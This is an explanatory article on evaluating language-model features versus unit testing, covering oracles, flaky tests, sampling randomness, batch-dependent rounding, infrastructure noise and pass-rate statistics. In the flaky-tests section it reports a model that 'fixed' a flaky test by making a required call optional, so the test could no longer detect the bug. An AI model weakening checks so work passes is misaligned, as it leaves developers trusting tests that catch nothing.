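# Why evaluating language-model features differs from unit testing

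## What a unit test assumes, and which assumptions a language model breaks

A unit test is an automatic check that a small piece of code gives the expected result for a fixed input. Programmers keep many of these tests alongside the code and rerun them after every change. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book on software engineering, describes how this practice helped the company's search server team. At one point around 2005, more than 80% of the server's releases contained bugs that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team began to require automated tests with every change, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half.

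A language-model feature is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from a prompt, a language model and the ordinary code around them. The language model is a program that generates text, and the prompt is the text it receives. Such a feature needs checking before release, and engineers naturally start with unit tests. Some of these tests work as usual, but others fail when nothing is wrong or pass when something is. This happens because unit tests assume a few conditions that a language model may not meet. Ordinary code meets them so reliably that programmers rarely have to think about them.

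### The anatomy of a unit test

Suppose a restaurant's ordering system has a function, `order_total`, that adds up the price of an order in cents. A unit test for it in the Python language takes four lines:

```python
def test_total_for_two_bowls():
    order = [{"item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 2}]   # fixed input
    total = order_total(order, {"vegan_bowl": 950})   # call
    assert total == 1900                              # assertion
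```

The assertion in the last line compares the result with the expected answer, and the test fails if they differ. Bender gives a smaller example, in which a calculator subtracts 5 from 2 and must return −3. Bender writes that all automated tests look much like this one at their core.

The test is useful because five things hold:

- The same input gives the same output. On unchanged code, a second run returns 1900 again.
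- The programmer knows the right answer beforehand, since two bowls at 950 cents cost 1900.
- Comparison exposes a wrong result. Every number except 1900 is wrong.
- Behaviour changes only when somebody changes the code or something it depends on, so a new failure points to a recent edit.
- Passing means that the code does the specified job, at least for this order.

Engineers work to keep these conditions true. Google's smallest class of tests must run in a single process without using the network or the disk, because those are the main causes of slow tests and varying results. If the code needs a database, the programmer replaces it with a test double, a lightweight stand-in that returns prepared answers. *De-Flake Your Tests* (Ziftci and Cavalcanti) describes deterministic results as a key assumption behind regression tests, which programmers rerun to make sure a change has not broken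 existing behaviour.

### A feature that turns a sentence into an order

Now the restaurant lets customers order in their own words. A customer types "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", and a language model turns the sentence into JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. The restaurant's system then executes the order. One correct output looks like this:

```json
{"items": [
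  {"item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 1, "extras": ["avocado"]},
  {"item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 1, "extras": []}
]}
```

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the output is complete. The prompt here consists of the developer's instructions, the menu and the customer's sentence. Developers usually write the fixed parts once, as a template with gaps for the rest. No programmer has written a rule for the phrase "only one with", so the way the feature handles it comes from the model's training and the prompt.

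A developer could still write a unit test that sends the avocado sentence and asserts that the output equals the JSON above. Each of the five conditions then fails, some more completely than others.

The output can change from one run to the next, partly because the choice of each token usually involves some randomness. One run may list the avocado bowl first, another may list it second, and a third may put avocado on both. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test of such output can pass once and fail the next time without any change to the system.

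The developer knows what the customer wants, but several different outputs could be correct. The two bowls can be listed in either order. If the restaurant's vegan bowl normally includes avocado, a correct order might remove it from one bowl and add nothing to the other. A patient developer could perhaps list every acceptable version of the JSON, but nobody could list every acceptable confirmation message to the customer. Huo and colleagues describe correctness here as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request has a range of acceptable answers.

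Comparison therefore no longer separates right outputs from wrong ones. Strict equality rejects a correct order that lists the bowls the other way round. A looser check, such as requiring valid JSON that contains the word "avocado", accepts an order that wrongly puts avocado on both bowls. The wrong order doesn't cause a crash either, because it contains only items on the menu, the till can price it, and the kitchen will cook it.

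Behaviour can also change while the restaurant's own code stays the same. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, list context, caching and model versions among the reasons why identical inputs can produce different outputs. A new model version is a changed dependency, which ordinary software has too, but here a small change can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. A new sentence in the prompt about gluten may alter how the model treats avocado. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, therefore count any change of model, prompt or setting as a new system under test. Their examples include temperature, which controls how far sampling spreads beyond the most probable next token.

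Finally, a passing test is weaker evidence about inputs that weren't tested. `order_total` is specified as a sum, and it uses the same multiplication for an order of three bowls as for an order of two. The ordering feature, however, is supposed to do whatever customers mean by what they type. If it handles "only one with avocado" correctly, that is some evidence that it will handle "avocado on just one of them", but no shared line of code guarantees that the model will treat the two phrases alike.

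Evaluators therefore use a different kind of check called an eval, which is a set of test cases that they run on a model or feature and score, usually reporting the result as a rate. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a test case as one input together with the criteria for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. Because outputs vary, evaluators run several trials of each test case. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, scores each trial. If the restaurant runs the avocado sentence twenty times and the grader accepts eighteen of the resulting orders, the pass rate for that test case is 90%.

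### The oracle problem

Part of this difficulty is decades older than language models. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever they use to decide whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In a later description, reproduced on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Howden says an oracle can take many forms, including tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements. The oracle in the test of `order_total` is the number 1900, which the programmer worked out by mental arithmetic, while the oracle for the avocado sentence is somebody's understanding of English.

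The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting, and especially of automating, such a source of right answers. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if no oracle exists for them or if checking their output takes impractical effort. Scientific simulations are typical, since people write them to find answers they do not know. As a partial solution, Weyuker noted that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The DevelopSense post illustrates this with the cosine function, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a result of 4.2 must be an error whatever the input. An order for three bowls in response to the avocado sentence is just as obviously wrong. Metamorphic testing builds on the same idea by checking how outputs for related inputs should relate to each other.

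Barr and colleagues give two definitions that help in judging any proposed check. Let *D* be the test oracle in use, and let *G* be an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. For a tested behaviour *a*:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*). Whatever the check accepts is really correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The check accepts everything that is really correct.

An unsound check produces false passes by accepting outputs that do not do the job, and an incomplete check produces false fails by rejecting outputs that do. Strict equality with one correct JSON order is sound, because it accepts nothing else, but it is far from complete. Requiring only valid JSON is complete, because every correct order in this system is valid JSON, but it is very unsound. For `order_total`, equality with 1900 is both sound and complete, which is why programmers can write such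 tests without meeting the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, an oracle cannot have both properties. They also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict.

When no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations. Even then, correctness may be the wrong thing to check. In the DevelopSense post, Michael Bolton objects to Howden's emphasis on correctness with the example of a calculator that computes 2 + 2 correctly but displays the 4 in white on a white background. Bolton prefers to think of an oracle as a means of recognising a problem, which suits the ordering feature.

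Language models are not the first commercial products to have this problem, either. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* quotes Adrian Cockcroft on Netflix's recommendation system around 2008. The catalogue changed constantly and every viewer saw different suggestions, so Netflix had to build new tools and practices for its test engineers. The problem has since become common, even in tasks such as taking an order, which used to be done through a form with buttons and so had an easy oracle.

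### Flaky tests

Ordinary test suites also contain flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same code. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests had some level of flakiness. A Google post from the following year used a narrower measure and reported that under 2% of tests had a flaky run in a single week. It also reported that larger tests were much more likely to be flaky.

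Even a low rate of flaky results causes many false alarms. Micco estimated that an average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so a 1.5% rate meant investigating about 15 spurious failures. About 84% of the pass-to-fail changes Google observed after code submissions involved a flaky test. Developers get used to dismissing false alarms and then dismiss real failures too.

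Companies therefore treat a flaky test as a defect. When a test at Google becomes too flaky, a monitoring tool takes it off the critical path and files a bug report. This makes sense because flakiness usually has a cause that engineers can find and remove. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) classified 559 reports of fixed flaky tests for the database SAP HANA. Concurrency problems, which involve the timing of parallel operations, accounted for 23% of the reports. Another 10% came from brittle oracles, such as a test that expected results in a fixed order when the database did not guarantee one. Only 4 reports were due to reliance on random behaviour.

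In a language-model feature, randomness is a normal part of how the central component works. According to the AI Alliance guide, older sources of varying behaviour, such as parallel processing or database access, usually sit at the edge of the application, where a test double can replace them. By contrast, developers add a generative model because they want its behaviour at the centre. For example, someone who asks twice for a haiku about spring expects two different poems.

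That argument applies only partly to the restaurant. Varied wording in a confirmation message is harmless and may even be pleasant, but if an order sometimes comes out with one portion of avocado and sometimes with two, that is an intermittent error. Measuring how much the output varies doesn't show which differences are acceptable, so the developer has to decide.

The standard remedies for flaky tests can hide real failures in a language-model feature. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Suppose the ordering feature gets the avocado sentence wrong in half of its runs, independently each time. The probability of three wrong runs in a row is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the feature would pass this rule seven times out of eight even though about half the customers who used that sentence would get the wrong food. Rerunning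 makes sense when the failure is noise in the test, but here a failed run means a wrong order for a customer who orders only once.

Loosening the assertion carries a similar risk. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that uses language models to repair flaky tests. In one of the paper's examples, a model that saw only the test code removed the flakiness by making a required function call optional. As a result, the test could no longer detect a missing call, which was the bug it existed to catch.

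### What ordinary unit tests still cover

Unit tests are still useful for a language-model feature because much of the feature is ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide such applications into three layers. The system shell is the surrounding code, which handles interfaces, processing before and after the model call, retries and timeouts. Prompt orchestration assembles the prompt from instructions, user input, outside information and earlier conversation. The inference core consists of the model, the method for choosing tokens and any safety mechanisms.

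Unit tests apply directly to the shell. At the restaurant this layer includes the code that reads the JSON, looks up each item on the menu, computes the price and sends the order to the kitchen. A programmer can test it by replacing the model with a fixed piece of text:

```python
def test_rejects_item_not_on_menu():
    reply = '{"items": [{"item": "beef_bowl", "quantity": 1}]}'
    result = read_order(reply, menu=["vegan_bowl"])
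    assert result.status == "rejected"
```

With the model removed, the input is fixed again and the right answer is clear. Prompt orchestration needs a mix of methods. A unit test can confirm that the prompt contains today's menu, but judging the instructions requires the model's output. For the inference core, Ma and colleagues call for probabilistic evaluation. They also warn that a fault in one layer can cause errors in another. If a bug in the shell drops avocado from the menu, the model receives a faulty prompt, and the resulting bad order looks like the model's mistake.

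Developers could make much more use of the tests that do apply. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, systems where a model works through a task by calling software tools. On average, about 22% of the lines were ordinary code whose behaviour depends on model output. Existing tests ran only 44% of that code and caught 33.6% of the small faults the researchers planted in it.

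Coverage varied widely around those averages, from 5% of lines in one agent to 93% in another, so thorough testing of this code is evidently possible. Tests covered 49% of lines across the same projects as a whole, which is hardly better, so the neglect is not limited to the code that handles model output. The gaps hid real faults, however. Xiong and colleagues used a tool that generates tests for this kind of code and found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

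## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

The avocado sentence can produce a correct order now and a wrong one a minute later partly because the model chooses tokens at random. The output can also vary because of rounding in the arithmetic, settings that have no effect and, when the model works as an agent, the machines on which it runs its tools. A developer can turn off some of this variation, but less than the available settings suggest.

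### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

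Suppose the restaurant's model has already written the first bowl, with avocado, and has reached the list of extras for the second. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three tokens are possible at this point, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Next token | Logit | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close the list (correct) | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| add avocado (wrong) | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
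| add tofu (wrong) | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At *T* = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 gives 66.5%. At *T* = 0.5 the formula doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0 before taking exponentials, which widens the gaps between them and raises the leading token's share. As *T* approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the token with the highest logit. Engineers call this greedy sampling.

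At *T* = 1, the feature would put avocado on both bowls in about a quarter of its runs. A developer who tested it at temperature zero would never see that error, because the model would always choose the token that closes the list. If the first two logits were swapped, the feature would get the order wrong in every run at temperature zero but right in about a quarter of runs at *T* = 1. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable token, whether or not it is correct. Tests therefore need to run at the temperature customers will get, which fits the advice of Dobslaw and colleagues to count a changed setting as a new system under test.

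Small chances of variation add up over a whole output. If an order takes 40 tokens and the most likely token has a 99% chance of being picked at each step, the feature picks the most likely token at all 40 steps in only about 67% of runs (0.99⁴⁰). Many of the other runs may differ harmlessly, for instance by listing the plain bowl first.

Many services offer a second control, top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains it with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p set to 0.5, the first two tokens add up to the limit, so the software never picks the third. In the restaurant example at *T* = 1, a top-p of 0.9 would rule out the tofu but not the second portion of avocado, since the two tokens other than tofu have a combined probability of 91%.

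A developer who sets none of these controls gets the provider's defaults, which the provider may not publish. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests to each hosted model it tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. The requests didn't specify a temperature, and the paper had to record the default sampling settings as unknown.

Random sampling can be repeated exactly. The software usually takes its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With a fixed seed and identical probabilities, a feature could pick the same tokens at any temperature. On most servers, however, the probabilities change slightly from one request to the next.

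### Rounding and server load

Google Cloud describes responses at temperature zero as only "mostly deterministic", although that setting should in theory remove the randomness. The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote in September 2025.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result, as two lines of Python show:

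```python
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20    # gives 0.0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)    # gives 0.1
```

The number `1e20` is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Adding 0.1 to it changes nothing, because the format stores too few digits to record such a small change, so the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The order of addition also matters with less extreme values. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

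A language model performs a very large number of additions to compute its logits, so a different order of addition can change their last digits. Many engineers attribute differences in order between two runs of the same prompt to concurrency. A graphics processor (GPU) spreads its work over many cores, and if each core adds its part to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first.

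Thinking Machines Lab accepts that this can happen but rejects it as the explanation for language models. The effect requires an operation called an atomic add, in which cores contribute to a shared total in no fixed order. The forward pass, the computation from input text to logits, typically contains no atomic adds, because programmers have found ways to combine the cores' results in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The lab's post includes a demonstration in which a GPU multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times. Every result is identical to the last bit, even though the cores work in parallel on floating-point numbers.

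The order of the additions changes because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently, and heavier traffic produces larger batches. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their work differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request, and all the cores stay busy. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits one sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

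So the server is deterministic in a narrow sense, because the same set of requests, handled together, gives the same results. But the restaurant controls only its own request. The avocado sentence might share the GPU with three other requests in the early morning and with fifty at lunchtime. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

A change in the last digits of the token scores usually has no visible effect, because one token leads by a wide margin. If two tokens are nearly tied, however, the change can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the output may diverge further.

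To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download and run. The runs produced 80 distinct outputs of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have come from later near-ties among the 992.

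Both continuations are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But the same kind of flip in the restaurant's order could add or remove an avocado. A short JSON order has fewer places for near-ties than a 1,000-token biography, so the figure of 80 versions is a poor guide to how often an order would change.

The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 outputs were identical. This strongly supports the batch explanation, because the cores still worked in parallel. The new kernels are slower, however, because they can't use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel for attention, the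 part of the model that relates tokens to one another, cut the time to 42 seconds.

### Which tokens are at risk

Comparing finished texts reveals a rounding difference only when it changes a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities instead. They ran exam questions through four open-weight models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, on four types of processor, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. They ran each configuration 50 times and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens varied at each step. They stopped each comparison where the texts first diverged, so that the probabilities being compared always followed the same text.

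About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% moved by as much as 5 points. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved the most, and the movement was negligible near 0 and 1. The pattern was similar in all four models and on all four processors. Model size had no clear effect in a further test on models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

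The softmax function explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the effect of a given change in a logit depends heavily on the token's starting probability. With only two candidate tokens, raising one logit by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but 99% only to about 99.1%. Rounding therefore matters most when two strong candidates are close, and has little effect when one token has a large lead.

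A result from Fu and colleagues complicates the account from Thinking Machines Lab. The probabilities still varied when they kept the number of requests in the batch fixed within each configuration and filled the other places with randomly chosen questions, so the number of requests can't be the only thing that matters. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that servers may process a long text in pieces, and that how they divide it can also change the order of addition. Perhaps the lengths of the neighbouring prompts had a similar effect.

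Fu and colleagues also expect rounding to have a non-negligible effect on sampled text at temperatures above zero. This seems a minor concern for a feature like the restaurant's. If a token has a 50% chance, sampling already leaves it out half the time, and a developer would need thousands of runs to notice that the chance had become 52%. More usefully, they suggest looking at the token probabilities from a single run to find places where the output could easily change. A 55% to 45% split between closing the list and adding avocado would be a warning even if the run happened to produce the right order.

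### Where developers can get repeatable output

Since the cause is known and a remedy exists, hosted services could in principle offer exact repetition, but most documentation available in late 2026 does not promise it. Google Cloud lets developers set a seed but describes the result as best effort, not guaranteed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists batching, unannounced model updates and replaced kernels as reasons why outputs from commercial services can differ at temperature zero. To limit the effect of these differences, the researchers ran any two methods being compared on the same day and repeated part of the work on an open-weight model.

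The AI company Cohere states in *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". In its documentation on seeds, Cohere also says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that model updates may change this. However, greedy sampling (temperature 0) alone cannot guarantee identical output on a server with varying load and ordinary kernels. A developer who relies on identical output should test for it with repeated requests, including some at busy times of day.

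Developers who run an open-weight model themselves have a better option in the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. LMSYS's post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes this mode, which builds on kernels from Thinking Machines Lab. LMSYS ran 50 trials of several tests with an 8-billion-parameter model. In the hardest test, which mixed prompts of very different lengths, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs from one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one.

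The deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. SGLang adds noise computed from the seed to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The choice follows the usual probabilities, but the same input and seed always give the same token. The average slowdown was 34.35% with the two fastest versions of the attention kernel. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. When the post appeared, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

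At least one major developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has since built the remedy into its own systems. *DeepSeek V4*, its report on the model of that name, lists batch-invariant and deterministic kernels among its engineering work. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) explains that these kernels help with debugging and keep the model's behaviour consistent during the later stages of training. This helps the company's engineers, but it does not by itself guarantee that customers of a hosted service will get the same output twice.

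The restaurant can therefore get identical outputs from the same prompt if it runs a suitable open-weight model and accepts a slower or more expensive server. With a hosted model, it should expect some variation even at temperature zero.

### Settings that have no effect

Some models do not let the developer choose the temperature. This is common among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, encountered this problem while testing 38 models on economics questions with the temperature set to zero throughout. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature parameter, and requests that include it return an error when sent directly to OpenAI.

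Akimitsu, however, sent all requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes them on to many providers, and there the same request succeeded. To find out why, Akimitsu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a question through the gateway with the temperature set to 1.5 and got a normal answer with no error. The gateway had accepted a setting that the model does not support, and the model had used its own default.

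DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, accepts a temperature setting but ignores it, according to DeepSeek's documentation. Akimitsu sent R1 the same question twice at temperature zero. Both runs gave the same correct answer, but the derivations differed, and one used about 13% more reasoning tokens than the other. In pilot runs on other questions, R1 changed its final answer between repeats in about one case in five.

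The restriction also applies to current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and a related setting called top-k, and warns that some values return an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that these three settings "will be ignored" for that model, which is also Anthropic's.

A developer who gets an error message knows that the setting does not work. When a gateway drops the setting silently, a test suite can contain `temperature=0` for months while the model samples at an unknown default. Someone who then sees two different orders from the avocado sentence might spend a day looking for a bug in the restaurant's code. Akimitsu's trick of sending an unusual value is a quick first check, and running one prompt several times shows how much the output varies.

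The check that Fu and colleagues propose may be unavailable for the same models. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, which Akimitsu quotes, also lists token probabilities as unsupported. Developers who use such a model have to run the same prompt repeatedly to see how its outputs vary.

### The test environment

The ordering feature makes a single call to the model, so its output depends on the prompt, the model and the server. An agent's output also depends on the computer it works on. A coding agent, for example, installs packages, runs programs and reads the results, and each step can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

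Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated that recommendation as a strict limit and shut down a task's container, the isolated environment in which the agent worked, as soon as it exceeded the limit. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

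The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from the strict maximum to no limit, keeping the Claude model, tasks and surrounding software the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points, more than the gap that often separates top models on a public ranking.

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but increased success by almost 4, because the extra memory was now helping the agent solve tasks. In one statistical task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which worked with generous memory but crashed under the strict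 limit. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. The limit therefore affected which approach succeeded, so the benchmark did not measure quite the same skill under strict and generous limits.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. With five times the usual memory, scores rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems, which the agent attempted ten times each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure this. It advises stating both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the system stops the task, and treating differences below 3 points with scepticism unless the test conditions match.

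The restaurant would face this problem if it turned the ordering feature into an agent that checks stock and delivery times before placing an order. A slow stock database could then make an order fail, and a developer reading only the pass rate would blame the model. The developer can avoid that mistake by recording time-outs and crashes separately from wrong orders, but should still count both as failures, because the customer doesn't get the right food in either case.

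### What repeatable output would not fix

Suppose the restaurant runs its own server with batch-invariant kernels and sets the temperature to zero. The avocado sentence then gives the same order every time, as long as nobody changes the prompt, the model or the software. When a customer complains, a developer can reproduce the error. But if the order has avocado on both bowls, every customer who types that sentence gets too much avocado. Running the test case twenty times gives the same wrong answer twenty times, so the developer has to decide how many different inputs to try instead of how many times to run each one.

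Customers also word the same request in different ways, and deterministic arithmetic does nothing to make the resulting orders agree.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared the effect of rewording a prompt with ordinary run-to-run variation in two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers repeated a prompt exactly at temperature zero, an average of 24% of outputs were distinct for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. When they varied the wording, still at temperature zero, the averages rose to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

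These figures count every difference in the text, including harmless ones, so they overstate the variation that would matter to a customer. Newer models may also react less to wording. Still, changing the wording more than doubled the share of distinct outputs in both models, and batch-invariant kernels would not remove that extra variation.

To measure the variation that matters in the ordering feature, a developer can write a dozen versions of the avocado request and compare the resulting orders as the kitchen would read them, ignoring the sequence of the bowls. The same caution applies to prompt edits. If adding a line about gluten corrects the avocado order on a deterministic server, the edit certainly caused the change, but the right and wrong orders may have been almost equally likely before it. The same line could make the order wrong for a customer who phrases the request differently.

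## Replacing pass or fail with a measured rate

After a developer edits the prompt, someone has to decide whether to release the new version. Ordinary code is released if every test passes. When outputs vary from run to run, that rule blocks good versions, and the obvious ways of relaxing it let bad ones through.

### What a green run is worth

Suppose the restaurant has 100 test cases, and the ordering feature gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Nearly two runs in three would therefore contain at least one failure, even if the feature had not changed. For the whole suite to pass nine times out of ten, each case would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

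Allowing each case up to three attempts, as Google does for tests marked as flaky, hides too many failures. A feature that gets 30% of its orders wrong would pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

Insisting on a clean record is safer, but a short clean record is weak evidence. Let *f* be the true failure rate on the avocado sentence. Twenty independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with 20 clean runs, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

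(1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The developer therefore can't rule out a failure rate of almost 14%, or about one order in seven.

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer. For *n* clean runs, taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. This gives 15% for 20 clean runs and 1% for 300. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a thousand orders would take about 3,000 clean runs.

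### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use two measures to describe repeated attempts. If a feature succeeds on a test case with probability *p* and its trials are independent, then

- pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds;
- pass^*k* = *p*^*k* is the probability that all *k* trials succeed.

For a feature with *p* = 0.9, pass@10 is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or 99.99999999%, but its pass^10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

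In its guide to agent evals, Anthropic recommends pass@*k* for tools where one success is enough and pass^*k* for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time. A coding tool that writes ten candidate repairs can use pass@10 if unit tests or another check can pick out a repair that works. The restaurant acts on the first order it gets, so a customer's chance of getting the right food is *p*. A regular who types the same sentence on ten different days has a 35% chance of getting the right lunch every time. The three-attempt rule is wrong for the restaurant because it measures pass@3, while customers get only one attempt.

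Both formulas apply to one test case at a time. Suppose the feature always handles nine sentences out of ten and never handles the tenth. Its average success rate is 90%, and repeating the trials changes nothing, so pass@10 and pass^10 averaged over the ten sentences are both 90% too. Putting 0.9 into the formulas would again give 99.99999999% and 35%, and both would be wrong. Evaluators therefore have to compute the measures for each case and then average them.

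### The error of a pass rate

Suppose the grader accepts 85 orders from 100 independent test cases, each run once. The restaurant wants to know the success rate over everything customers might type, and a different 100 sentences would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far such a score typically lies from the true rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* cases it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

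or 3.6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 78% to 92%. If another 100 cases gave a score of 80% next week, that alone would be poor evidence of a decline. Halving the error takes four times as many cases, because *n* is under the square root.

The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that with fewer than a few hundred cases, this method usually makes the error bars too small, often dramatically. The 20 clean runs are the extreme case, because with *p* = 1 the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the developer knew that the feature never fails.

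Better intervals are as easy to compute. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a changed agent has got worse, uses the Wilson interval, which gives sensible results even for small samples. The interval is 77% to 91% for 85 passes in 100, and 84% to 100% for 20 passes in 20.

### More trials or more test cases

With a budget of 1,000 model calls, the restaurant could run 1,000 sentences once each or 100 sentences ten times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that settles the choice. Let *x* be the feature's long-run success rate on a test case, and let σ² be the variance of a single trial around that rate. With *n* independent cases and *K* trials of each, the variance of the average score is

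(Var(*x*) + E[σ²] / *K*) / *n*

Var(*x*) measures how much the cases differ in difficulty, and E[σ²] is the average variance between trials of the same case. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Running more trials per case shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both.

Miller's example assumes that success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is then 1/12. A case with success rate *x* has a trial variance of *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A budget of 1,000 calls gives these standard errors:

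| Test cases | Trials of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 6.6 points |

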